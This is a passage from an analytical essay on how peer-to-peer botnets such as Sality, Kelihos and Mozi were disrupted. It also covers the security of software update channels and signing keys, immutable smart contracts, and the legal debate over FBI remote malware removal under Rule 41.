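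Partitioning cuts the links between infected machines without adding new ones. The operator has no sinkholes to attack, but the defenders cannot see the machines they have cut off or change their approach later. A sinkhole logs infected machines and when each was last active, which helps others find and clean them. Rossow and colleagues therefore prefer sinkholing and regard partitioning as a last resort. They tried partitioning on only one machine at a time.

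In those small tests, the researchers isolated a single node in every botnet. A node behind a router could stay isolated for good, because no other node could contact it to restore its links. A publicly reachable node soon recovered, because other nodes still had its address and sent it new entries. Defenders therefore have to reach nearly the whole backbone within a short time, or the part they missed will repair the rest.

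Some peer-to-peer botnets were harder to take down than others. Kelihos nodes gave priority to the newest entries in their peer lists and let other nodes replace the whole list, so false entries soon spread from node to node without further help. ZeroAccess nodes overwrote their lists within seconds, so sinkholes had to keep advertising themselves. A prototype attack could still replace a node's entire list. The researchers expected a full attack on either family to succeed.

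Zeus was harder to take down because its nodes had backup ways to reconnect. A node that had received no update for seven days tried a set of built-in addresses, and if that failed, it tried 1,000 domain names that changed every week. Defenders who poisoned only the peer lists would soon have lost control of the machines again, so they also needed the domain registries of several countries to block those names.

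Rossow and colleagues concluded that every real botnet they had studied was vulnerable to at least one form of disruption. This doesn't show that defenders could have shut them all down in 2013, because a method that can disrupt a botnet may not be practical to sustain across a million machines for years. The researchers knew of no practical way to do so for Sality.

### How Sality lost its peers

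Sality appeared in 2003 as a virus that infected program files and spread when people copied those files between computers, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. The peer-to-peer version followed in early 2008 and lasted for about 18 of Sality's 23 years. The operator used this network to install other malware, including programs that stole passwords, sent spam or flooded websites with traffic.

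Sality's reputation system was the defence that impressed Rossow and colleagues. Each node checked the peers on its list every 40 minutes. Peers gained reputation when they answered correctly and lost it when they failed to answer. Nodes told each other only about peers with a good reputation, and a newcomer could replace only badly rated peers on a list.

The researchers' sinkholes earned a good reputation in the Sality botnet by following its protocol strictly, and their addresses spread to many machines behind routers. But the genuine peers had good reputations too, so they stayed on the lists alongside the sinkholes. The researchers found just one way to spoil a well-rated entry, and it worked only on publicly reachable machines, so they judged Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

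On 31 August 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike removed the genuine peers as well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the company's explanation, CrowdStrike manipulated the protocol during the regular 40-minute checks so that infected machines dropped the publicly reachable nodes, or "super peers", that they depended on. It then put sinkholes on the emptied lists to follow the operation's progress and identify victims. A peer could earn a good reputation by answering the botnet's checks, regardless of who was running it.

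Tillmann Werner co-wrote the 2013 study and was one of the CrowdStrike researchers behind the takedown, which he described to Reuters as the most complex the company had attempted. The earlier verdict on Sality was reasonable, but it was based on a capable team's failure to find a weakness. Like a red team's failure to break into a helicopter, that is evidence about the searchers as well as the design.

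The takedown was also an eclipse attack of the kind described for Bitcoin, but against a whole network instead of a single victim. It didn't let CrowdStrike issue Sality's commands, so the patching premise may have been true of Sality to the end, even though the operator lost control.

### Why the operator could not repair the protocol

CrowdStrike's *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation* (2026) argues that Sality's protocol could not be repaired, which made every weakness in it permanent. The way Sality spread helps explain this. Each infected program file contained a copy of the malware as it was on the day of infection, so old files kept starting old versions on new machines. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that infections "regenerated continuously" without any effort by the operator.

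To change the protocol, an operator would have had to reach all those copies, including those on memory sticks and switched-off computers. Updated machines would also have had to keep using the old protocol to stay in contact with machines that hadn't been updated, so the weakness would have remained for as long as the old copies mattered.

Version four of Sality fixed the critical hole in version three, but Rossow and colleagues report that the two versions formed separate networks that used the same peer-to-peer protocol. In November 2012 the network with the hole still had nearly ten times as many addresses as the repaired one. The operator apparently either couldn't or didn't bother to upgrade the machines that were already infected.

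Sality lasted a long time because it spread through files, but this also kept its faults in circulation. When a network has no working way to replace its own software, its opponents can study one fixed design for as long as they like, and CrowdStrike's researchers needed a lot of time to analyze Sality's.

### How much of the account others confirm

According to the U.S. Department of Justice announcement *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, CrowdStrike carried out a "peer-to-peer sinkhole operation" with American and foreign authorities. US agencies seized domains linked to Sality, and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. The announcement doesn't include the number of machines involved or address whether the operator could regain control.

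Only CrowdStrike makes the stronger claim, that it made the operation irrecoverable (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). CrowdStrike has the best data, but it also sells protection against botnets, so it has an interest in claiming complete success. The Record is more cautious, noting that nobody has publicly identified or arrested the operator, who may yet try to rebuild the network or develop a replacement.

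Since September, nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how many machines are still isolated. There is a fairly good technical case that the isolation is permanent, because an operator can't send a repair to machines that no longer listen to any genuine peer. But this depends on CrowdStrike having reached nearly all the publicly reachable nodes, since a surviving group could put genuine addresses back into circulation. Files infected before the takedown are another uncertainty. A machine that catches Sality from an old memory stick next year will start with a copy that the operation never touched, and that copy could rejoin the network if any genuine peer is left to answer it.

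The figures for Sality's size also conflict. Kapko writes that it infected more than 11 million devices, but The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 11 million unique Internet addresses over the botnet's whole life and put its peak at up to one million machines. Infosecurity Magazine, also citing Europol, says over one million. The address count doesn't show how many machines were infected. If addresses changed as much as they did in Zeus, a network that used a million addresses a day could easily pass 11 million within months.

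The Record and Infosecurity Magazine report that CrowdStrike cut off more than 15,000 machines. Smith, who consulted the company's report on 4 September, gives a figure of more than 33,000 in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*. The higher number may include machines that contacted the sinkholes after the first count, but this is a guess.

Either figure means that most of Sality had disappeared before the takedown. In November 2012, its two networks together had about a million active addresses a day. Falling to 15,000 or 33,000 in just under 14 years means losing about 98 or 97 per cent, or halving every two to three years. Comparing addresses with machines exaggerates the decline somewhat, but not enough to change that conclusion. New infections did not keep up with those lost when antivirus programs removed them or when people replaced old computers.

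The premise that the network replaces the nodes it loses was therefore false for Sality during most of its life as a peer-to-peer network. Its architecture delayed its end but did not prevent it. By 2026 it was also a small target compared with four botnets dismantled that March, which TechCentral.ie reports had together infected more than three million Internet-connected devices.

It is unclear how much Sality's design contributed to its long survival. Rossow and colleagues warn against using a botnet's age as a measure of its resilience, because ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived and was also fairly easy to sinkhole. Sality may have survived partly because few people thought a takedown was worth the effort. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator used the malware that Sality mainly distributed to steal at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency over roughly eight years, a minimum of just under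 $20,000 a year. Europol had supported work against the botnet since 2017, and in the final weeks the partners held weekly calls to coordinate four countries and two private organisations. A takedown was possible, but Sality's design made it a lot of work relative to the amount being stolen.

### Isolated machines are still infected

Cutting a machine off from its operator doesn't remove the malware. Smith explains that an isolated Sality machine can't receive new instructions or programs, but whatever the operator had already installed stays active.

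Some malware needs no further orders once it is installed. EggJagger, the program that Sality mainly distributed in its last eight years, watches for cryptocurrency addresses that the user copies and replaces them with the operator's. A copy installed before the takedown can presumably keep doing this, so victims' payments would still reach the operator even though the operator can no longer contact the machine.

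Isolated machines can also infect others. Sality spread through shared files and removable drives, so it did not need the peer-to-peer network to spread. In the epidemic model, sinkholing changes neither the spreading rate β nor the cleaning rate δ. It stops the operator from using the isolated machines, as well as any machines infected later that also find no genuine peers.

The sinkholes help with cleaning indirectly. Infected machines now contact computers that CrowdStrike controls, which shows the company where they are. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious activity online, passes this information to Internet providers and national response teams so that they can warn the owners. The owners then have to clean their machines, and the slow clean-up of Conficker suggests that this may take a long time.

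Leftover infections can become dangerous again. CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026) describes the return of Retadup, a worm that spread on USB sticks and received commands from central servers. In 2019 the French police took over those servers and used them to make the worm delete itself from more than 850,000 machines. It survived on old USB sticks and on computers with no Internet connection.

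In 2024, after the domain names of the former control servers had become available again, unknown attackers registered them. When somebody plugs in an old infected USB stick, the worm now contacts one of these domains and downloads modern malware. The security company Kaspersky says its products blocked about 15,000 such attacks between January and September 2026, in countries including Russia, Peru, Angola and Bolivia.

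Anybody could buy Retadup's central point, but the same trick would not be enough to revive Sality's own network, because Sality's commands need a signature. However, infected machines could have fetched new programs from some of the seized domains, according to The Record. In 2013, Rossow and colleagues had pointed to a related danger, that malware Sality had installed earlier might provide the backup channel Sality itself lacked. The authorities will have to keep the seized domains away from criminals for as long as machines keep contacting them, which may be many years.

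### Kelihos, GameOver Zeus, Glassworm and KadNap

A takedown may not end the operator's business. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos, a botnet that mainly sent spam, in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. The operator did not regain control of the machines either time, but a new version appeared after each takedown. The third version used essentially the same protocol, and Rossow and colleagues expected the same attack to work on it.

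A third version of Kelihos did appear, and Tillmann Werner sinkholed it live at a security conference in February 2013. US authorities sinkholed a later version in April 2017, and this time Spanish police arrested the operator, Peter Levashov, who later pleaded guilty in an American court. The earlier operations had succeeded against the networks, but the person who could build another one was still free. Sality's operator is also free, although gathering new machines would take far longer than writing new software.

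An international operation led by the FBI took down GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, in 2014. It combined an attack on the peer lists with action by the domain registries, as Rossow and colleagues had predicted a lasting takedown would require. Prosecutors charged a Russian man, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him. Within weeks, criminals were distributing a new version of Zeus without a peer-to-peer layer. CrowdStrike compares its method against Sality with the operations against GameOver Zeus and the last Kelihos botnet.

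Glassworm, malware that spread through add-ons for programming tools, is a more recent example of why defenders need to block every backup. It had four channels for receiving instructions, including a blockchain and a peer-to-peer table, a directory that many computers store jointly. In May 2026 defenders cut all four at once, because infected machines could have used any remaining channel to find the others. Nobody can delete an entry from a blockchain, but an entry that only gives a server's address is useless once the server is gone. A channel that relies on a highly decentralised system can therefore still have a weak point in the server it leads to.

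KadNap, a botnet of home routers and similar devices, also used a peer-to-peer table to hide the location of its control servers. An Internet provider that identifies the servers can block traffic to them, as the telecoms company Lumen did on its own network, without dismantling the table or accessing the infected devices. This protects against the botnet only where that provider carries the traffic.

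Glassworm and KadNap were only partly decentralised. Sality is better evidence about networks with no single point of failure, because its nodes passed commands to one another and had no backup channel.

### How far the evidence carries

A list of cases like this can be biased toward successes, because successful takedowns get press releases and failed ones don't. The 2013 study is less prone to this bias because it was meant to cover every peer-to-peer botnet active at the time, whether or not anyone had disrupted it. The study found a usable weakness in all eleven botnets, but they came from only four families, and botnets within a family share most of their design, so the finding is closer to four observations than to eleven.

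By 2013 researchers had published several designs for botnets more resilient than these, and Rossow and colleagues knew of no real botnet that used them. Criminals seem to have built what was good enough to make money. The failure of their botnets doesn't prove that a careful builder with more resources would fail too, but such a builder would still face the two intrinsic weaknesses of any network that relies on strangers and has no authority to vouch for them.

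Defenders could also attack a criminal botnet's income. Rossow and colleagues suggest feeding Zeus large amounts of false banking data until its stolen data was worthless, or blocking spam from every address that a sensor had recorded. Neither method would disrupt the connections between bots, and neither would work against a network that doesn't have to earn money.

Defenders can also sometimes disinfect machines remotely by exploiting flaws in the malware, but in 2013 the security community considered this unethical because a mistake could damage innocent people's computers. Some critics objected even to sinkholing, because it involves contacting those computers without permission. An intruder who didn't care about the damage would have had more options than the police, so the record of takedowns probably understates how vulnerable these botnets were.

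Isolation also seriously harms a network only if its nodes need to communicate. A botnet operator who loses contact with the infected machines cannot send them new orders, and so loses nearly all use of them. The Slammer worm took no orders and its copies never needed to find each other, so cutting the links between them would only have limited where they could spread.

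## Who can issue a patch, and who holds the keys

CrowdStrike cut Sality's machines off from their operator but couldn't issue them new software because it didn't have the signing key. This fits the patching premise, that nodes accept only changes an outsider cannot authorise. But the premise covers only outsiders, and in most networks either one person with a key or several people who have to agree can authorise a change. If nobody can, someone has to break in to repair the network, which is sometimes impossible.

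Most changes reach nodes through an update channel. A developer turns source code into a program, signs it, and puts it on a server or passes it to other nodes. Each node downloads the program, checks the signature and replaces its old software. An attacker who gets the signing key, or alters the program before the developer signs it, can change the software on every node that trusts the channel.

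### Mozi

Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, digital cameras and similar devices, which it entered through weak or default passwords. Antoniuk reports in *A 'kill switch' deliberately shut down notorious Mozi botnet, researchers say* that it infected more than 1.5 million of them from 2019 onwards. Chinese police arrested its creators in 2021, but the botnet kept gaining thousands of devices a day for two more years, according to the news site OODA Loop. The removal premise would predict roughly this, since the network had no centre.

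Mozi then nearly vanished, with activity falling in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. On 27 September, researchers at the Slovak security company ESET captured a control message with instructions for infected devices to download and install an update. Someone had sent it eight times. According to ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity, the update stopped the original Mozi program, took its place on the device, switched off some remote-login services and blocked several network ports. The sender had signed it with the correct private key.

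Blocking ports and login services probably also made the devices harder to reinfect. If so, in the epidemic model's terms, the sender cleaned and immunised the hosts in one step, which defenders had failed to do with Conficker in six years.

Nobody has publicly established who sent the message. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) suggests either the botnet's creators or the Chinese police, who may have forced the creators to help. OODA Loop reports the second as ESET's likely explanation, but ESET left the question open. The message was captured seven weeks after the first drop, so the link between them is an inference. It is a good one, because the sequence of one country and then another a week later looks deliberate, and few people could have had the key.

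The sender could issue the update without seizing a server or guessing any passwords. Mozi had a point of control even though it had no single point of failure, and the arrests alone had not involved using it. The update starts up with the device, just as the old program did, so the owners of those routers and cameras are still running a stranger's code, though it is much less harmful.

### Emotet

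Emotet spread through spam and installed other criminals' malware for a fee. Unlike Mozi, it depended on central servers, so it is evidence about update channels, not decentralisation. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police in several countries took over those servers in January 2021. They found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to be infected, and replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected machines then downloaded that file through Emotet's own update mechanism.

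The file first cut the machines off from the criminals, and it also contained a routine to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's clock. Germany's federal police led this part, as a Europol spokesperson confirmed in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Early reports gave the date as 25 March because the program counted months from zero. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the three-month wait gave administrators time to look for other infections. Sending code through a botnet was legally delicate even with good intentions, and they point out that the American affidavit was careful to state that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the malware.

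The police file did not remove any other malware that Emotet had installed. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet came back in November 2021. The operators of TrickBot, a different botnet, installed a new version of Emotet on machines they already controlled. An update can remove every copy it reaches, but it doesn't prevent reinfection or stop the malware's authors.

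### When a trusted update does the damage

A legitimate owner's update channel is just as powerful, and two well-known failures show it from different sides.

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion for managing computer networks. Intruders got into the system the company used to build Orion and added a backdoor as the code was compiled. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The intruders went on to exploit only a small fraction of those customers, including nine federal agencies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

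The SolarWinds attackers did not need to steal the signing key, because they inserted their code while the source was being built into the finished program, before SolarWinds signed it. Customers who checked the signature correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds. Reading the source code would not have revealed the change, as with Thompson's corrupted compiler.

The second failure, at CrowdStrike, involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a small data file to its security software on customers' Windows machines. The file made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and the error crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines by then, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. Slammer, the fastest worm of its day, infected some 75,000 machines in total. Machines are already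 set up to receive updates, so an update doesn't have to search for hosts and find a way in, as a worm does.

The fix was harder to deliver than the faulty update. Many of the machines kept crashing at startup before they could download anything, so people had to repair them by hand, one at a time. A bad update can therefore disable the channel needed to correct it.

The usual precaution is to send an update to a few machines first and wait. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But waiting also delays urgent repairs.

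### Splitting the power to sign

If one key can change every node, its theft or loss is a disaster. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the update systems then in use and found that they had little or no defence against a stolen key. Such thefts had already put millions of machines at risk. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Notes from CCS'10* (2010) comments on the paper that doing without signed updates does not solve the problem, because all software has flaws and attackers will sooner or later use them.

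In one common and particularly fragile arrangement, nodes check that they are connected to the right server and then install whatever it sends them. The secret key must therefore be on the server, so anyone who breaks in gets the key too. In a talk about securing updates for cars, Justin Cappos, one of the paper's co-authors, said such systems "give up everything" after a break-in, according to LWN, a news site for programmers.

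The Update Framework, a design that grew out of the 2010 paper, divides the work among four kinds of key:

- Root keys state which other keys are valid, so their holders can replace a stolen key. They stay offline.
- Targets keys sign the list of approved files.
- A snapshot key signs a record of which versions belong together.
- A timestamp key signs a short statement of what is current. The statement soon expires, so a node notices if someone is hiding a newer version from it.

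Only the timestamp key has to stay on a connected server. A thief who takes it can keep nodes from learning about new updates for a while but can't make them install a program of the thief's choice. The version records also stop an attacker from offering an old program whose signature is still valid but whose flaws are public. Such an attack works like replaying an old command to a botnet.

For the most important keys, the framework can require several signatures. Suppose that there are five keys, each with a 10 per cent chance that someone steals it and, separately, a 10 per cent chance that its holder loses it. If an update needs k signatures out of five, thieves can sign once they have k keys. The owners can no longer sign once they have lost 6 − k. The chance that exactly i of the five keys go missing is

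C(5, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(5−i),

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from five. With three signatures required, the chance of a successful theft is the sum for i = 3, 4 and 5, which is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.001 per cent, or about 0.86 per cent. Losing control also takes three missing keys, so its chance is the same.

| Rule | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the owners no longer can |
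|---|---|---|
| A single key | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures makes theft almost impossible, but it leaves a 41 per cent chance that the owners lock themselves out and nobody can patch the network. Requiring three of five makes both theft and lockout nearly 12 times less likely than with a single key. An owner who fears theft much more than lockout might still prefer four of five.

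Nodes can enforce the rule by counting signatures, as The Update Framework does. Alternatively, the holders can share one key that none of them has in full. To require three of five, someone picks a curve

y = d + ax + bx²,

where d is the signing key and a and b are random, and gives holder number x the value of y at x. Three points fix such a curve, but two don't. With d = 7, a = 2 and b = 1, the first three holders get 10, 15 and 22, and

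3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

recovers the key. Real systems use remainders after division by a huge prime, so that two shares reveal nothing at all about d.

The holders never have to put the key together, either. In some schemes, a signature is the message's digest multiplied by the key, using arithmetic that makes the multiplication infeasible to undo. Each of the three holders multiplies the digest by their own share, and someone combines the results with the same weights of 3, −3 and 1. The result is one ordinary signature, with no sign that several people made it. An outsider studying the network might therefore think it has one key holder when it has five, or the reverse.

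### What the five keys have in common

The figures in the table apply only if thefts and losses are independent, and often they aren't. The holders may use the same brand of key-storage device, work in the same office or be subject to the same court.

If a tenth of each key's 10 per cent risk of theft comes from something that would expose all five keys at once, the chance that thieves defeat the three-of-five rule rises from 0.86 to 1.6 per cent, and the chance that they defeat the five-of-five rule rises from 0.001 to about 1 per cent. If everything that threatens one key threatens all of them, as when all five are in one safe, both rules have a 10 per cent chance of theft and a 10 per cent chance of loss, the same as a single key.

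Replacing missing keys promptly reduces the risk. If each key has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen over a year, and the holders replace every stolen key at the end of each month, thieves need to take three keys within the same month. Under the three-of-five rule, this cuts their chance over the whole year from 0.86 per cent to about 0.008 per cent. But a theft is harder to notice than a loss, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. A holder who makes a test signature every month will find out if the key is gone, but not if it has been copied.

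Requiring several signatures would not have helped SolarWinds if five honest people had signed the same altered program. Each signer has to check the program independently, for example by building it from the source code on their own machine and comparing the result with the others'. If the signers only approve what the build system gives them, whoever controls the build system controls what gets released, however many keys there are.

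### Contracts that nobody can change

A designer can avoid the risk of a stolen key by not creating one. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, holds and pays out money according to its code. That code stays as published unless its developers build in a way to change it.

Parity, a company that wrote software for Ethereum, offered wallets that required several keys to approve a payment. In July 2017 thieves exploited a flaw in them, and Parity published a corrected version. To save money, the new wallets called one shared contract instead of each containing the full code. The contract's address was permanently written into them.

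The shared contract could act as a wallet, and nobody had claimed ownership of it. On 6 November a user known as devops199 claimed it, apparently while experimenting, and then deleted it using a function reserved for the owner. This disabled 587 wallets containing about 514,000 ether, worth around $150 million at the time. Nobody had stolen the wallets' keys, and the owners could still sign payments, but the code needed to carry out those payments was gone.

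Ethereum kept running on thousands of machines throughout, and it could have lost most of them without losing any data. But the wallets on it still depended on one piece of code. Nobody could redirect them to a new copy, so the only remedy was to change the rules of Ethereum as a whole, and the proposals to do that failed.

However, the shared contract still had a point of control, because anyone could have taken ownership of it and deleted it, even though nobody could patch it. To rule out tampering, a designer must remove every privileged function, not just the ability to issue updates.

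Tornado Cash's developers gave up control more thoroughly. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that mix users' deposits so that observers can't easily tell who is paying whom. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, but neither the Treasury nor the developers could turn them off.

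On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law applies to property, and the judges held that the unchangeable contracts aren't property because no one can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. The ruling covered only the unchangeable contracts and didn't protect the developers from prosecution. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

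An attack in May 2023 shows fairly clearly which parts of Tornado Cash could be changed and which couldn't. Holders of a special token voted on changes to the project. An attacker got them to approve a proposal with a hidden function, then used it to gain about 1.2 million votes, more than all the genuine voters had. This let the attacker withdraw the tokens that voters had deposited, but not the users' money in the mixing contracts, which no vote could change.

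The same property therefore protected Tornado Cash's users but harmed Parity's. No one has found a fatal flaw in Tornado Cash's contracts, while a stranger found one in Parity's by accident within four months.

### A worm that installed patches

If the nodes won't accept an outsider's update, the outsider can try to get in through a flaw and repair them from inside. Someone tried this on a large scale in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster was spreading through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. About a week after Blaster appeared, another worm, Welchia, began entering machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004.

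Welchia sent out so many test messages to find new hosts that it clogged whole networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in system. It also restarted computers without asking, whatever their owners were using them for. Nobody had tested the patch on those machines, and the owners had no one to call if it failed.

Some of this was bad design, and a slower worm would have caused less congestion. But a self-spreading repair has to spread at least as fast as a harmful worm to overtake it, and that speed generates the traffic that causes most of the damage from fast worms. The repair's author also can't easily stop it after noticing a mistake, unless it has a stop command like the one Shoch and Hupp built into their worm. That command would be one more point of control for somebody to steal.

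### Removals with a warrant

Since then, American authorities have repaired strangers' machines with a court's permission and without letting the repair spread. Prosecutors rely on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that a judge could normally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district. A large botnet has machines in all 94 federal districts, and the Justice Department said it was impossible to coordinate 94 warrants. Since 2016, one judge can authorise a remote search of computers anywhere in the country if the investigation concerns the offence of damaging computers without authorisation and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

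The rule lets agents search computers remotely and "seize or copy" information, but it doesn't mention deleting or repairing anything. Prosecutors argue that removing malware counts as seizing it because malware is a tool of crime.

In an early use of the new rule in 2017, agents redirected machines infected with Kelihos to an FBI sinkhole. According to Techdirt's *FBI Tries New Rule 41 Changes On For Size*, the FBI wasn't sure it needed a warrant for this. Later operations went further and changed what was on the machines.

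In April 2021 the FBI removed web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely) from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. Many other owners had already deleted theirs. According to the Justice Department (2021), agents sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete it. The agents didn't patch the flaws the intruders had used to get in or look for other malware.

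In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese state used for spying, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The French police had taken over the hackers' control server, Courthouse News reports, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested before using. The operation lasted about five months and took nine warrants, presumably because agents normally have to carry out a warrant within 14 days.

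At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). That is more than ten times the number of machines cleaned. Changing addresses, repairs by owners and offline machines probably contribute to the gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

The two operations of this kind in 2026 differed. In April the FBI sent commands to TP-Link home routers that Russian military intelligence had reconfigured to intercept passwords. The commands restored the proper settings and closed the attackers' way in, so this was more fully a patch than the Exchange operation. The Justice Department says the routers were in more than 23 states but doesn't say how many there were. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number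 in the thousands, though the official announcement uses "thousands" only for routers hacked worldwide.

According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), authorities removed the Gootloader malware in November from over 100 servers that criminals were using to spread it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. For those computers, the authorities relied on notifying the owners.

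| Operation | What agents changed | Reported scale in the US | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Deleted one group's web shells | Hundreds of servers | The original flaws and any other malware |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Triggered the malware's own delete command | About 4,258 computers and networks | The risk of reinfection |
| TP-Link routers, 2026 | Reset settings and closed the way in | More than 23 states, no count | Outdated routers and firmware |
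| Gootloader, 2026 | Removed malware from servers (worldwide figure) | Over 100 servers | Infected computers of ordinary users |

All of these numbers are small compared with the million or so machines in a large botnet. The operations also worked partly because the criminals had been careless. PlugX accepted commands from whoever ran its server. If it had required commands to be signed with a key that only the hackers had, the French police could not have deleted it even after seizing the server.

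But such a check protects only the malware's own channel. In the router operation, agents sent commands directly to the routers. A network can reliably block patches only if it fully controls its hosts, and software running on other people's computers usually doesn't.

### Objections to repair by warrant

Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, accepts that these operations have been useful and apparently harmless, but objects to the legal theory behind them. Search warrants are meant for investigating suspects, but these operations use them to repair victims' machines. A single judge hears only the government's side and decides whether there is probable cause, not whether the repair might go wrong. If the government may delete code because it is a tool of crime, a later government could use the same argument against file-sharing programs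 or encrypted messaging. Edgar quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who thought the FBI had "crossed a Rubicon" with the Exchange operation.

Rule 41 doesn't currently allow most of what Edgar fears, because it requires damaged computers or a concealed location. He acknowledges this but says the rule could easily expand. He prefers a specific law that permits removal only from hijacked devices, forbids copying anything else, lets judges get independent technical advice and requires an audit afterwards. The technical advice seems the most valuable. Even CrowdStrike caused a crash when updating its own software on its customers' machines, which it did every day, whereas the FBI is working on machines it has never seen.

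Another complaint concerns the FBI's 2023 warrant against Qakbot, a botnet that installed ransomware. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software On People’s Computers* (2023) argues that the five-page warrant in effect authorised a search of every computer the FBI reached, without clearly explaining how agents would know which were infected. The warrant was limited to computers that had Qakbot and were in contact with its servers. That contact is a reasonable sign of infection, but the owners had to trust the FBI to interpret it correctly.

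Owners also tend to find out late. Agents have to make "reasonable efforts" to notify them, which may mean an email or a message from the Internet provider. Judges often allow a delay so that the criminals don't learn of the operation in advance. Edgar notes that the delay could be up to 60 days for the removal of malware from hundreds of home routers in January 2024.

Another approach is to involve the owners. Edgar mentions Coreflood, a botnet that the FBI fought in 2011. Under a court order, the government replaced the botnet's command servers and used the new ones to tell the malware on victims' machines to stop running. Internet providers also warned customers whose machines were infected, and the FBI asked owners for consent before the more intrusive step of sending a command to uninstall the malware. The number of infected American machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000.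 Edgar takes the remainder as proof that voluntary methods have limits, but because the operation wasn't purely voluntary, the fall doesn't show how much warnings can achieve by themselves.

### When refusing patches protects a network

A network that refuses all patches avoids bad updates at the price of keeping its flaws. A rough calculation shows which matters more. Let λ be the yearly chance that someone discovers a flaw capable of wrecking the network, s the share of such flaws that the owners would fix before anyone used them, and μ the yearly chance that someone misuses the update channel. While these chances are small, a network that accepts no patches faces a yearly risk of λ. A network that accepts them faces about μ + (1 − s)λ. Patching is therefore safer if

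s × λ > μ.

If the owners fix 80 per cent of flaws in time and use a single key with a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft, patching is worthwhile only if λ is above 12.5 per cent. Requiring three of five such keys, each stored independently, lowers μ to 0.86 per cent and the threshold to about 1.1 per cent, so protecting the keys better weakens the case for refusing patches.

Nobody knows λ in advance, but its rough size depends on the software. It might be under 1 per cent a year for a short program that does one fixed job and that experts have verified or attacked for years. It is certainly higher for a program with millions of lines that deals with new file formats and hardware. Even a moderate risk adds up when nobody can reduce it. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of a fatal discovery within ten years is 40 per cent. λ may also rise for old code, since searching for flaws is becoming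 cheaper.

Self-replication makes refusing patches riskier, because old copies can go on producing more long after someone has written a better version, as Sality's did.

It also matters whether users can leave, because a network that never changes is easier to accept when each user can abandon it than when they, or their machines, are permanently tied to it. If someone found a flaw in Tornado Cash's contracts tomorrow, users who heard in time could withdraw their money and move to a corrected version, but the owners of the frozen Parity wallets could not withdraw theirs.

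Some designers compromise by letting key holders sign a change that takes effect only after, say, two weeks. Users can read it in the meantime and leave if they don't like it, and a thief who steals the keys can't act before anyone notices. But the delay also applies to repairs, so if a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, attackers have two weeks to exploit it.

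## What decentralisation costs in control

Requiring several signatures, or a two-week wait before a change takes effect, makes a network harder to steal but also harder for its owners to run. To stop or steer it, they have to agree on a change, get it to the nodes and have the nodes adopt it. Their control can be measured by how many people must agree, how fast the change spreads and what share of the nodes adopt it.

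Agreement quickly gets harder as more people gain a veto. If ten people can each block a change and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of approving it, the change passes 60 per cent of the time. With 50 people, it passes 8 per cent of the time. In an emergency the odds are better, because everyone can see the same problem.

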